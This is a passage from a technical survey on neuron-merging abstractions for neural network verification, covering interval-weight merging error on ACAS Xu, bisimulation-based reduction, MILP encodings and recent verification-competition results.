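Each merged layer widens the range of values entering the next one, so the errors multiply. One example is a network that copies its single input x, in [0, 1], through six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Every neuron in the first hidden layer has an incoming weight of 1. Each later hidden neuron has a weight of 1 from its counterpart in the previous layer and 0 from the other 49. The output is the average of the last hidden layer, so y = x.

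Suppose we merge each hidden layer into one neuron. Each of the 2,500 weights between two consecutive hidden layers is either 0 or 1, so their hull is [0, 1], and the merged weight is 50 · [0, 1] = [0, 50]. The merged network has five such weights. The weights to the output are all 1/50, so they merge into exactly 1. The output range is therefore [0, 50⁵], with an upper end of 312,500,000 instead of 1.

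This network has no negative weights, so merging cannot lose any cancellation between positive and negative terms, and interval propagation on the original network gives exactly [0, 1]. The whole error therefore comes from the hulls and the group size. The merged network's range is computed as if every neuron received the full value of all 50 neurons in the previous layer, although each receives the value of only one in the original network.

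When the outgoing weights have both signs, merging also loses the cancellation between positive and negative terms. Suppose 50 neurons all have the value 1, and each outgoing weight is 1 or −1 at random. The terms mostly cancel, and the sum typically has a size of about √50, or 7. The merged weight is [−50, 50] unless all the signs agree. For n independent weights with mean zero, the typical size of the true sum grows like √n, while the merged bound grows like n.

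Over six hidden layers of 50 such neurons, the merged bound grows by a factor of 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. A factor of √50 per layer would give 50³ = 125,000, and ReLU lowers the true growth further by setting some values to zero. The merged range is therefore more than 100,000 times too wide.

Interval propagation would cause some of this error even without merging. For linear networks with normally distributed random weights, Mao and colleagues divide the average true width by the average width from interval propagation. With one hidden layer of n neurons, this ratio falls like 1/√n. It is 0.056 for 500 neurons, and their formula gives about 0.18 for 50. The ratio falls at least exponentially as layers are added. For a random linear network with the depth and width of ACAS Xu, their bound implies that interval propagation gives ranges at least 180 times too wide on average.

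Training can change this greatly. Mao and colleagues measured the same ratio for very small input sets in four-layer image classifiers. It was 0.001 in a network trained on images slightly altered to fool it. In a network trained to have tight interval bounds for alterations of the same size, it was 0.803, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.0%. Random weights are therefore only a rough guide to the growth in a trained network.

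They do allow a direct comparison between interval propagation and whole-layer merging. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how the average interval grows from layer to layer when the weights are independent and symmetric around zero. With interval propagation, each layer of n neurons multiplies the width by

(n / 2) · (average absolute weight).

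For a whole-layer merge, the corresponding factor is

n · (largest absolute weight),

if the largest and smallest weights are about equally far from zero. Both factors contain n, because the original network also adds up n terms. Merging makes the bound worse in two ways. It replaces the average weight by the largest one, and it gives all n neurons the most harmful sign at once, while in the original network only about half of them have it.

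Shi and colleagues give a factor of √n / 4 per layer for interval propagation under a widely used weight initialization, where n is the number of neurons per layer. Weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n produce this factor. The largest of many such weights is close to 1/√n, so the factor for merging a whole layer is about √n, four times as large. With 50 neurons per layer, the factor is about 1.8 for interval propagation and 7.1 for whole-layer merging. Over the five steps between six hidden layers, these compound to about 17 and 18,000. The gap is wider still if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

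### Ranges measured on ACAS Xu

Published experiments on ACAS Xu show ranges about as wide as this kind of growth would produce. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal built merged networks with 2 to 32 merged neurons and found that the upper end of the range fell as the number of neurons rose, most steeply at first. The lower end was 0 in every run, but we can learn little from this because their output neurons also apply ReLU.

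Lal and Prabhakar published ranges for the "clear of conflict" score of four ACAS Xu networks, which they call N1 to N4. They computed a range for each network at each of three group sizes. The table gives the upper ends of these ranges.

| Network | Groups of eight | Groups of four | Groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2.97 × 10¹⁵ | 7.67 × 10¹³ | 3.26 × 10¹¹ |
| N2 | 2.87 × 10¹⁴ | 1.03 × 10¹³ | 1.54 × 10¹¹ |
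| N3 | 1.09 × 10¹⁵ | 4.19 × 10¹³ | 2.99 × 10¹¹ |
| N4 | 1.49 × 10¹⁴ | 4.62 × 10¹² | 3.92 × 10¹⁰ |

These values show the scale of the error but are not guaranteed bounds, because the method that produced them has a flaw that can misplace the ends of a range. The computation took about 1.2 seconds per network with groups of eight and between 3.7 and 5.6 seconds with groups of two.

The requirement was that the score stay below a threshold, which appears in the paper as "1012" but must be 10¹² with the superscript lost. Lal and Prabhakar report that they could prove the requirement for all four networks with groups of two, but not with larger groups. The highest value for groups of two is 3.26 × 10¹¹ and the lowest for groups of four is 4.62 × 10¹², so the threshold has to lie between them.

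A bound of 10¹² is extremely loose. The original requirement, from Katz and colleagues, sets a threshold of 1,500. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. If both papers use the same units, 10¹² is about 670 million times that threshold. Even the best value in the table, 3.92 × 10¹⁰ for N4, is 26 million times the threshold, which is too high to prove the requirement.

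For N1, the upper end of the range falls by a factor of 39 when the groups shrink from eight neurons to four, and by a further factor of 235 when they shrink from four to two. Factors of this size seem to arise because the group size multiplies the weights once in each of six hidden layers, so halving it should lower the bound by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. The average factor per halving is 95 for N1, 43 for N2, 60 for N3 and 62 for N4.

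This argument is incomplete, because halving the size of each group also doubles the number of groups. Each neuron in the next layer then adds up twice as many terms, each multiplied by a factor half as large. If the weight hulls stayed the same, the bound would not change. The bound would improve by a factor of 2 per layer in the copying network if matching neurons were always in the same group, because each group there has nonzero weights to only one group in the next layer. The layers of an ACAS Xu network are fully connected, so the improvement has to come from narrower hulls.

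Smaller groups narrow the hulls considerably. The weight between two groups of eight neurons covers 64 original weights, compared with 16 for groups of four and 4 for groups of two. For normally distributed random weights, the largest of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the largest of 16 and 1.0 for the largest of 4. The bound should therefore fall by a factor of about 1.3 per layer when the group size drops from eight to four, and about 1.7 when it drops from four to two.

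The measured factors for N1, spread evenly over six layers, are 1.8 and 2.5 per layer. Both are larger than the random model predicts, but the second halving still brings more improvement than the first, as it does in the model and in the other three networks. A likely reason for the larger factors is that trained networks have a few unusually large weights, and smaller groups keep these from affecting as many other neurons.

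### Ranges in a control loop

Lal and Prabhakar also tested a controller for TORA, a standard control problem involving a cart with a rotor. The controller has four inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output. At each step, it reads the state and computes an output, which becomes part of the next state, so any error in the range goes back into the network. The table shows the range of the state variable that is set to the controller's output.

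| Steps | Original network | 7 merged neurons per layer | 13 merged neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2.64, 2.84] | [6.0, 3.11 × 10⁷] | [5.0, 6.8 × 10⁶] |
| 4 | [3.25, 3.38] | [0, 2.28 × 10¹⁴] | [0, 1.06 × 10¹³] |
| 6 | [2.80, 2.94] | [0, 1.67 × 10²¹] | [0, 1.66 × 10¹⁹] |
| 8 | [3.64, 2.84] | [0, 7.79 × 10²⁰] | [0, 1.23 × 10¹⁸] |

The original network's range is never wider than 0.2 in the first three rows. With 7 merged neurons per layer, the upper end grows by a factor of 7.3 million between steps 2 and 4 and again between steps 4 and 6, or about 2,700 per step. With 13 merged neurons, nearly twice as many, it still grows by a factor of about 1,250 per step. Each pass through the loop acts like adding more layers to the network, so the error keeps multiplying at a steady rate.

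After two steps, the merged ranges start at 6.0 and 5.0, so they don't contain the original network's range of [2.64, 2.84], as sound ranges would. The flaw in the computation may be the reason. In the last row, the lower end of the original network's range is above the upper end, which is probably a misprint. The merged ranges in that row are also narrower than after six steps, and the paper doesn't explain why.

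The merged networks were much faster, but their speed doesn't make a range from 0 to 10²⁰ useful. After two steps, the average time per step was 0.11 seconds with 7 merged neurons per layer, against 13.73 seconds for the original network. After eight steps, the advantage was smaller, with averages of 1.46 and 14.29 seconds.

### An independent comparison

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) found the same problem with a different test. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, they applied the 2019 merging rule to an ACAS Xu network and to networks that recognise handwritten digits, check the sound of industrial machines and detect people in photographs. They sampled 10,000 inputs at each of several distances from a chosen centre and recorded the largest gap between the merged network's bounds and the true output. They describe the gaps as "extremely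 large".

In the test by Manino and colleagues, each sample is a single input rather than a range. Interval propagation on the original network would give the exact output for such an input, so the gap comes entirely from the merged network. However, they merged random pairs of neurons one after another. If their program follows the 2019 rule at each step, the repeated doubling of weights adds to the gap.

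They also varied the number of merged layers, using their own merging method. The gap shrank as they left more of the early layers unmerged, apart from a few exceptions they attributed to random sampling.

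## How the choice of neurons to merge changes the range

The soundness theorem holds for every partition, so the choice of groups affects only the width of the range. Any method of choosing them is therefore sound, and the first experiment with merged networks used random groups.

### Random partitions of an ACAS Xu network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal randomly divided the hidden neurons of one ACAS Xu network into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups. These numbers must be per layer, since six hidden layers need at least six merged neurons. For each number, they drew 30 partitions and recorded the lowest, average and highest values for the upper end of the output range. The upper end fell steeply over the first few increases in the number of groups, but it also varied between partitions with the same number of groups. With two groups, the highest value was about twice the lowest.

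A factor of 2 is small for a network with six hidden layers, because a difference of 12% per layer is enough to produce it (1.12⁶ ≈ 2). Random partitions probably differ so little because they all produce wide hulls. A random group of about 25 neurons almost always contains both large positive and large negative outgoing weights. If 25 neurons of a layer have positive weights to some neuron in the next layer and the other 25 have negative ones, only one of the roughly 5.6 × 10¹⁴ ways to divide the layer into two groups separates the signs, so thirty random draws would almost certainly miss it.

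The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a good choice of neurons could narrow the range. In the four-neuron network of the previous section, the worse pairing gave a range almost six times as wide as the better one.

Two of the three reviewers of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper asked about the choice of neurons to merge. One wanted a comparison of different partitioning schemes, with timings, and the other wanted the strategies and the considerations behind them stated explicitly. The third reviewer objected that the paper had a single experiment on a "rather toy neural network" and no comparison with other methods. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal replied that they had used random partitions to show that cleverer ones were needed, and that finding them would take new foundations and much more research.

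### Which neurons are alike

The excess width comes from differences within a group, so neurons in the same group should have similar incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. If n neurons are identical in all three, each has the same value h and outgoing weight w, and the merged neuron contributes exactly n · w · h.

Identical incoming weights are not enough. Take

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x)

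y = h₁ − h₂

Before merging, the output is always 0. The merged neuron correctly computes ReLU(x), but its outgoing weight is 2 · [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. For x between 0 and 1, merging therefore widens the output range from the single number 0 to [−2, 2].

Identical outgoing weights are not enough to preserve the output range either. If h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(3x) and y = h₁ + h₂, the output is 4x on the same inputs. The merged network has m = ReLU([1, 3] · x) and y = 2m, so the upper end of its output range is 6 instead of 4.

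For two neurons, we can put a number on the damage. Let u₁(s) and u₂(s) be their incoming weights from neuron s, b₁ and b₂ their biases, and w₁ and w₂ their outgoing weights to some neuron of the next layer. If the previous layer is unmerged and has the values v(s), the merged neuron's value is uncertain by at most

D = |b₁ − b₂| + Σ |u₁(s) − u₂(s)| · |v(s)|

and the width of its contribution to the next neuron is at most

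2 · v_high · |w₁ − w₂| + 2 · min(|w₁|, |w₂|) · D,

where v_high is the merged neuron's highest value. Consider three neurons with one input, which equals 1, and no biases. Neuron A has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, B has 1.5 and 2, and C has 1 and 0.5. Merging A with C costs a width of 3, although their incoming weights are identical. Merging A with B costs only 2.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses a simpler criterion. It merges the pair of neurons for which the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights is smallest. In the example, this would merge A with C. The criterion suits the paper's own merging rule, which first sorts neurons by the sign and direction of their effect on the output. If it were used alone to build an INN, the pair with outgoing weights 1 and −1 would count as a perfect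 match.

Two neurons in a ReLU network can have different weights but contribute equally to the output, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Suppose h₁ = ReLU(x) has outgoing weight 3 and h₂ = ReLU(3x) has outgoing weight 1. For positive x, each contributes 3x, so the total is 6x. Merging them directly gives 2 · [1, 3] · [1, 3] · x, which ranges from 2x to 18x. If we first rescale h₂ to ReLU(x) with outgoing weight 3, the two neurons are identical and the merge is exact. It therefore makes sense to bring all neurons of a layer to a common scale before comparing them.

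One reason the rule is hard to satisfy in a real network is that a neuron in an ACAS Xu hidden layer usually has 50 outgoing weights, and a good partner has to match the signs of all of them. If the signs were random, two neurons would agree in all 50 with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a layer has only 1,225 pairs. So nearly every merge in such a layer mixes signs in at least one outgoing weight.

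The best way to group the neurons in one layer also depends on the groups in the layers next to it. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 3 from s₁ and a weight of 1 from s₂. Their incoming weights are identical, so merging them loses no precision on that side. But if we also merge s₁ and s₂, the weight becomes 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6].

### Exact merging by bisimulation

Some merges lose no precision. In computer science, a bisimulation groups a system's states so that the members of a group behave alike at every step and one state can replace the whole group. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies this idea to neural networks. A partition of the neurons is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same pre-sum from every group of the previous layer, where the pre-sum is the total of a neuron's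 incoming weights from that group.

The merged network is then an ordinary network with the pre-sums as its weights. In an example from Prabhakar, two source neurons form a group. One receiving neuron has weights 1 and 3 from them, and the other has weights 2 and 2. Both pre-sums are 4, so the receiving neurons can also form a group, with a merged weight of 4. The merge is exact if the two source neurons always have the same value v, because both receiving neurons then get 4v. If their biases are also equal, the receiving neurons have equal values after the activation function, so the same argument applies layer by layer, starting from the unmerged inputs. It holds for values of any sign and for any activation function.

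Merging the pair with outgoing weights 1 and −1 loses no precision here. The two neurons always have the same value, so adding their outgoing weights to get 0 gives the correct contribution. Neurons in a bisimulation don't need similar outgoing weights.

Applying the INN rule to the weights 1, 3, 2 and 2 gives 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6], which contains 4. The sum of n weights always lies between n times the smallest and n times the largest, so Prabhakar's exact network is one instance of the INN built from the same partition. All the excess width comes from the other instances, which the 2019 rule must include because it applies whether or not the neurons in a group have equal values.

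A coarsest bisimulation always exists, and Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds it. The algorithm first groups the neurons of each layer that share an activation function and a bias. Whenever the members of a group have different pre-sums from some group of the previous layer, it splits them into subgroups with equal pre-sums, and it stops when no such group is left. For a network with n neurons and m connections that shrinks to k neurons, the running time grows like k · (m + n log n). As printed, the algorithm starts with all the inputs in a single group and never splits it, which would preserve the outputs only for inputs whose components are all equal. For the result to hold in general, each input has to start in its own group.

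Exact merging is rarely possible. When the inputs are kept separate, two neurons in the first hidden layer can share a group only if their biases and all their incoming weights are equal, which almost never happens in trained networks. Prabhakar acknowledges that many networks allow little reduction of this kind. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* also preserves the outputs exactly, without data or retraining. It uses lumpability, a related way of merging the states of a random process.

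### Approximate bisimulation

Prabhakar's approximate version allows the biases and the pre-sums within a group to differ by up to a tolerance δ. The merged network copies its weights and biases from members of the group. For example, two neurons with pre-sums of 0.8 and 1.0 can be merged when δ = 0.2, with a weight of either 0.8 or 1.0. The result is an ordinary network, which existing solvers can handle, but its output can differ from the original network's. A sound range therefore requires bounding this difference and widening the computed range by that bound at both ends.

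For a ReLU network, let a be the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. Prabhakar's proof shows that each layer multiplies the error by at most 2a and adds a new error b, which is at least δ and grows with the size of the inputs. After k layers, the error is at most

((2a)ᵏ − 1) · b / (2a − 1).

The theorem has 2/a in place of the first 2a, but the recursion in the proof gives 2a. With 2/a, the error would seem to shrink as wide networks get deeper.

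The bound is very loose. For a network with the dimensions of ACAS Xu and no weight larger than 1, 2a is 100 and k is 7, so the error bound is about 10¹² · b. Guaranteeing an output error below 1 would require δ to be below 10⁻¹², which would make the neurons in a group practically equal. The true error may be far smaller, but that can't be proved with this formula.

Choosing the groups also becomes harder. If three neurons have pre-sums of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ = 0.2, the first two can be merged, and so can the last two, but not all three. No single coarsest partition exists, so an algorithm has to choose which pair to merge.

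Computing the error for the two specific networks avoids the loose formula. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, combine the original and reduced networks and use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing all possible outputs, to bound the distance between their outputs on the same inputs. They used this to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks. Because the combined network includes the original one, the method seems useful mainly when one error computation serves many later checks.

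### Clustering by observed activations

Weights are only an indirect sign of what a neuron does, so *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares the neurons' behaviour instead. It runs the network on a finite set of inputs X and records each neuron's value on every input, so 1,000 inputs give each neuron a list of 1,000 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups the neurons of a layer whose lists are close together. In each cluster, the method deletes every neuron except the one nearest the centre, which keeps its own incoming weights and takes over the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights.

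Starting at the first hidden layer and working forward, a search looks for the smallest number of clusters in each layer that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold. In tests on networks that recognise handwritten digits, Ashok and colleagues removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50, 13.3% with layers of 100, and 61.7% with layers of 1,000, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Wide networks evidently contain many near-duplicate neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have hidden layers of the same size as the first of these networks, which suggests that they have little redundancy to exploit. Ashok and colleagues did not test ACAS Xu, partly because its networks are so compact and partly because its training data is hard to get.

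Their first error bound adds up the distances between the deleted neurons and their representatives, carried forward through the weights. It holds for the inputs in X. On other inputs, two neurons with the same record can behave differently, as in this network:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

If X consists of the inputs 0 and 1, both neurons have the values 0 and 1, so their distance is zero. Merging them gives an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the reduced network outputs 0 everywhere. This is correct on X, as the bound guarantees. But the original network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, and its range over all inputs from 0 to 1 is [0, 0.5], while the reduced network's range contains only 0.

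An INN built from the same group is sound on all inputs. It has m = ReLU([1, 2] · x + [−1, 0]) and y = [−2, 2] · m, so its output range is [−4, 4]. This range contains the true one but is sixteen times as wide.

Ashok and colleagues also describe a way to transfer a robustness proof, which shows that small changes to an image don't change its classification, from the reduced network to the original. They compute ranges for the reduced network with DeepPoly, an existing verification tool, and widen them at each layer by the measured distances. They state that the widened ranges contain those DeepPoly would have given for the original network, but this is false in the example. For inputs within 0.5 of x = 0, the measured distance is zero, so the widened range is still just 0, while the original network's output reaches 0.5. The transfer is safe only if the neurons stay within the measured distance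 of each other between the sampled inputs, and the clustering does not guarantee this.

With this reservation, their results show how abruptly such a method can stop working. DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images on a network with six layers of 300 neurons, in 48 minutes. After Ashok and colleagues removed 14.7% of the neurons, they could transfer proofs for 195 images, and the whole process took 36 minutes. At 18.1%, the number fell to 63. They then removed 25 more neurons and could transfer no proofs. All 25 came from the earliest layer they had reduced, where errors pass through more weights before reaching the output. DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust for 196 images, so the loss came entirely from the widening.

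Observed activations can still help to choose which neurons an INN merges, since the INN is sound for any choice of groups. But activations don't reflect a neuron's outgoing weights. A method for choosing the groups would also have to compare those weights, or it would readily merge pairs like the one with weights 1 and −1.

Ladner and Althoff, in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, avoid the gap between sampled inputs by reducing the network while verifying it, for one particular input set and requirement. Their method is sound for ReLU and for smooth activation functions such as tanh. It tunes its own parameters to make the network as small as possible while still proving the requirement.

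### Interval weights for tanh networks

A group at Gustave Eiffel University in France has also studied merging with interval weights, in Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues (2022), *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification*, and later papers. One of its members summarised a rule for merging two neurons in a talk, Meyer (2024), *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*. The rule applies to activation functions that are increasing and odd (f(−z) = −f(z)), such as tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The incoming weights become an interval, as in the 2019 rule, but the outgoing weight is the sum of the absolute values of the two original ones.

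Absolute values work for tanh neurons because reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves its contribution unchanged. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight can therefore be given a positive one before the merge.

This changes which neurons are good to merge. For example, if two neurons both compute tanh(x) and have outgoing weights of 1 and 3 to a single output, the merged neuron's outgoing weight is their sum, 4, which is exact, whereas the 2019 formula would give 2 · [1, 3] = [2, 6]. The outgoing weights no longer have to match in size, but they still have to match in sign. If the weights are 1 and −1, the second neuron becomes tanh(−x) with weight 1, and the merged neuron has incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weight 2. The true output is 0, but for positive x the merged output can be anything between −2 · tanh(x) and 2 · tanh(x).

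Meyer's slides give no criterion for choosing which two neurons to merge and no measured ranges. They list combining these interval networks with the group's own method for computing output ranges as future work.

### Searching for a partition

Trying every partition to find the best one is infeasible, because each candidate would need its own output range analysis. A layer of 50 neurons has about 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ partitions, and six such layers have about 4 × 10²⁸³ combinations of partitions. Fixing the group size helps very little, since 50 neurons can still be divided into 25 pairs in about 5.8 × 10³¹ ways.

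A greedy search takes much less computation. It starts with single neurons and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until few enough are left. For a layer of 50 neurons, it needs only 20,825 comparisons, even if it continues until one group remains and compares every pair again at each step. It may miss the best partition, because an early merge can rule out a better combination later, and because it usually treats the layers separately. The search should only decide the groups, and the INN should still be built from the original network in a single step.

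### Refinement after a failed proof

Refinement works in the opposite direction, splitting the groups of a coarse partition only where necessary for the proof. Elboher et al. and *Abstraction and Refinement* both use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard scheme from program verification. The solver first tries to prove the requirement on the merged network. If it succeeds, the requirement also holds for the original network. If it fails, it returns a counterexample, an input for which the merged network breaks the requirement. The method then runs the original network on that input, which takes almost no time. If the original also breaks the requirement, the network is unsafe and the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it comes only from the merging, and the method splits a group and tries again.

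A small network shows how a spurious counterexample can guide the split. It has three identical hidden neurons, h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = ReLU(x), and the output

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

For x between 0 and 1, y equals x. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2. Merging all three neurons gives an outgoing weight of 3 · [−1, 1] = [−3, 3], so the solver finds an output of 3 at x = 1. The original network outputs 1 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious.

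The merged network's output reaches 3 only when all three neurons have an outgoing weight of 1. The actual weight is 1 for h₁ and h₂ but −1 for h₃, so h₃ accounts for the whole error of 2. Separating h₃ from the other two gives y = 2m − h₃, where m = ReLU(x). The output range is then exactly [0, 1], which proves the requirement. Separating h₁ instead leaves the group {h₂, h₃} with the weight [−2, 2]. This raises the lower end of the range from −3 to −1, but the upper end stays at 1 + 2 = 3, so the proof fails again.

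In deeper networks, it is less clear which group caused the counterexample, because errors from several layers combine in one output. A single split may also fail to remove the counterexample, since the merged network can still produce the same bad output through another group.

Refinement always ends, because every split adds a merged neuron and the last possible partition is the original network. With six layers of 50 neurons, and each layer starting as one group, at most 294 splits are possible. If every INN is built directly from the original network, a split can never widen the exact range. But each failed attempt requires a full run of the solver, and the network grows with every split. If a proof needs nearly all the neurons to be separate, refinement takes longer than verifying the original network directly. The way the groups are split therefore strongly affects speed. *Abstraction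 and Refinement* reports that its method ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the most closely related earlier method.

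## Computing the output range of the merged network

A merged network has few neurons, but its weights are intervals, and most solvers work with single numbers. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal therefore translated the merged network into a mixed integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver such as Gurobi then searches for the largest and smallest value of each output in separate runs, so the five ACAS Xu scores need ten runs.

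### The constraints for one neuron

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal encode each weight using only the two ends of its interval. If each weight were instead a variable that could take any value in its interval, the solver would have to multiply it by the value of a neuron, which is also a variable, and a product of two variables is not linear.

Let v(s) be the values of the neurons in the previous layer. The lowest weights and bias of a neuron give one weighted sum, and the highest give another:

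L = Σ w_min(s) · v(s) + b_min

U = Σ w_max(s) · v(s) + b_max

The neuron's own value v′ has to satisfy four constraints, in which M is a large constant and z is a variable that must be 0 or 1:

v′ ≥ L

v′ ≥ 0

v′ ≤ U + M · z

v′ ≤ M · (1 − z)

The variable z selects the ReLU case. When z = 0, the neuron is active and v′ can be any non-negative number between L and U. When z = 1, the neuron is inactive and the last constraint forces v′ to be 0. Since U may be negative, the term M · z raises the upper limit enough to allow v′ = 0. The constraint v′ ≥ L still applies, so the solver can set z = 1 only if L ≤ 0, which means that some choice of weights and bias makes the neuron inactive.

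If no value v(s) is negative, these constraints allow exactly the sums that the weights and bias can produce. Every choice of weights and bias gives a sum between L and U, and moving them gradually from their lowest to their highest values produces every sum in between. Each neuron has its own weights, so a choice for one neuron does not restrict the others. The solver therefore finds the exact output range of the merged network, apart from rounding.

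The better pairing of the earlier four-neuron network shows the constraints at work. Its merged neurons are p = ReLU([1, 1.1] · x) and q = ReLU([3, 3.2] · x), with x between 0 and 1. Both are active for positive x, so their constraints become x ≤ p ≤ 1.1x and 3x ≤ q ≤ 3.2x. The output neuron has no ReLU and needs no z:

2p − 2q ≤ y ≤ 2.4p − 1.8q

Because p and q are both tied to the same variable x, these constraints give the range [−4.4, 0] found earlier.

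The program needs one variable z for each ReLU neuron. A complete ACAS Xu network has 300 of these neurons in its hidden layers, and a merged network with five groups per layer has 30. In the worst case, merging reduces the number of combinations of z values from about 10⁹⁰ to about 10⁹.

### The choice of M

M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any weighted sum in the network, for every allowed input and choice of weights. If M is too small, the result is unsound. With M = 2, for example, no neuron could have a value above 2, even if its true value were 3. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal suggest estimating M from the sizes of the weight matrices, the biases and a box around the input set.

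A very large M is safe in theory but slows the solver down. MILP solvers begin by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on v′ then gives 2v′ ≤ U + M, so v′ can reach (U + M) / 2. If U is 2 and M is 100, v′ can reach 51, and the solver has to examine z = 0 and z = 1 separately before it can rule this value out. With M = 4, v′ would be at most 3 at this stage, and the solver could discard many cases earlier.

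Large constants also cause rounding problems. Solvers compute with limited precision, so they accept values of z that are very close to 0 or 1. If M is 10¹⁰ and the solver accepts z = 10⁻⁶ as 0, M · z is 10,000, and the neuron's value can exceed its true upper limit by that much.

Merging makes a large M hard to avoid because it multiplies weights by the group size at every layer. The merged ACAS Xu networks have outputs above 10¹⁰ even with groups of two, and M must be larger still. A partition that produces wide weight intervals therefore widens the output range and also makes the program harder to solve. Computing a separate M for each neuron by interval propagation would at least keep the constants small in the early layers.

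### Negative inputs

Replacing an interval weight with its endpoints works only when the values it multiplies are non-negative. If v(s) is negative, the highest weight gives the lowest product, so L can be larger than U.

Suppose a neuron has one input x = −1, the interval weight [1, 2] and the bias 3. Its true value is 3 − w for some w between 1 and 2, so it can be anything in [1, 2]. But the formulas give L = 1 · (−1) + 3 = 2 and U = 2 · (−1) + 3 = 1. If z = 0, v′ must be at least 2 and at most 1. If z = 1, v′ must be 0 and at least 2. The constraints therefore have no solution.

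Here the solver would at least report that something is wrong. If x varies between −1 and 1, however, it returns a wrong range without warning. L is then x + 3 and U is 2x + 3. The constraints require L ≤ U, which excludes every negative x, so the solver returns [3, 5] when the true range is [1, 5]. It would therefore wrongly confirm that the output stays above 2.5.

Only negative inputs can cause this error, because ReLU makes the hidden neurons' values non-negative. In ACAS Xu, for example, an input angle may be negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state their correctness theorem for arbitrary values, but their proof assumes that a lower weight always gives a lower product. The theorem therefore needs the condition that the inputs are non-negative.

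One fix is to split the input set into regions in which no input changes sign. Where an input is negative, L should use its highest weight and U its lowest. In the example with x = −1, this gives L = −2 + 3 = 1 and U = −1 + 3 = 2, which is correct. Lal and Prabhakar split the inputs this way for a different method of computing ranges. If all n inputs can be either positive or negative, there are 2ⁿ regions, or 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and each region needs separate solver runs.

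The other repair is to shift the inputs before merging, so that each has a minimum of 0. Suppose the neuron in the example comes from merging two neurons with the sums x + 3 and 2x + 3, where x lies between −1 and 1. Substituting x = u − 1 gives u + 2 and 2u + 1, with u between 0 and 2. This changes only the biases, and the original network still computes the same function. Merging then gives the weight [1, 2] and the bias [1, 2], and the encoding is valid because u is never negative.

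Shifting avoids the 32 regions, but it changes the merged network. In this example, the largest value rises from 5 to 6 because the merged neuron can combine the weight 2 of one neuron with the bias 2 of the other. The same shift has the opposite effect for the sums x + 1 and 2x + 2. It turns them into u and 2u, which have equal biases, so merging no longer widens the bias.

The shift should come before merging because the weights are then still single numbers, so each new bias is exact. After merging, the new bias would have to include a multiple of a weight interval, which can widen the bias. Leaving the first hidden layer unmerged also avoids the problem, but in ACAS Xu this keeps 50 of the 300 hidden neurons.

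### Solving times in 2019 and now

In the 2019 experiments, building a merged ACAS Xu network and writing down its constraints took gradually longer as the number of merged neurons grew. Gurobi's solving time made up most of the total and rose steeply beyond a certain size. Gurobi failed on the complete network, which Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal took as evidence that merging was useful.

That comparison is now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 yes-or-no checks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The tools were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

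Most checks took these tools a few seconds. One of the hardest took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1. The first 45 checks in the results seem to test the same bound on the "clear of conflict" score that Reluplex proved for 41 networks in about 110 hours. PyRAT proved all 45 in just over a minute, though on a modern graphics processor.

These tools compute linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron instead of passing the whole network to a MILP solver. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases and compute tighter bounds for each. α,β-CROWN does use a MILP for some smaller networks, but it first computes tight bounds for the hidden neurons, which greatly reduces the constants.

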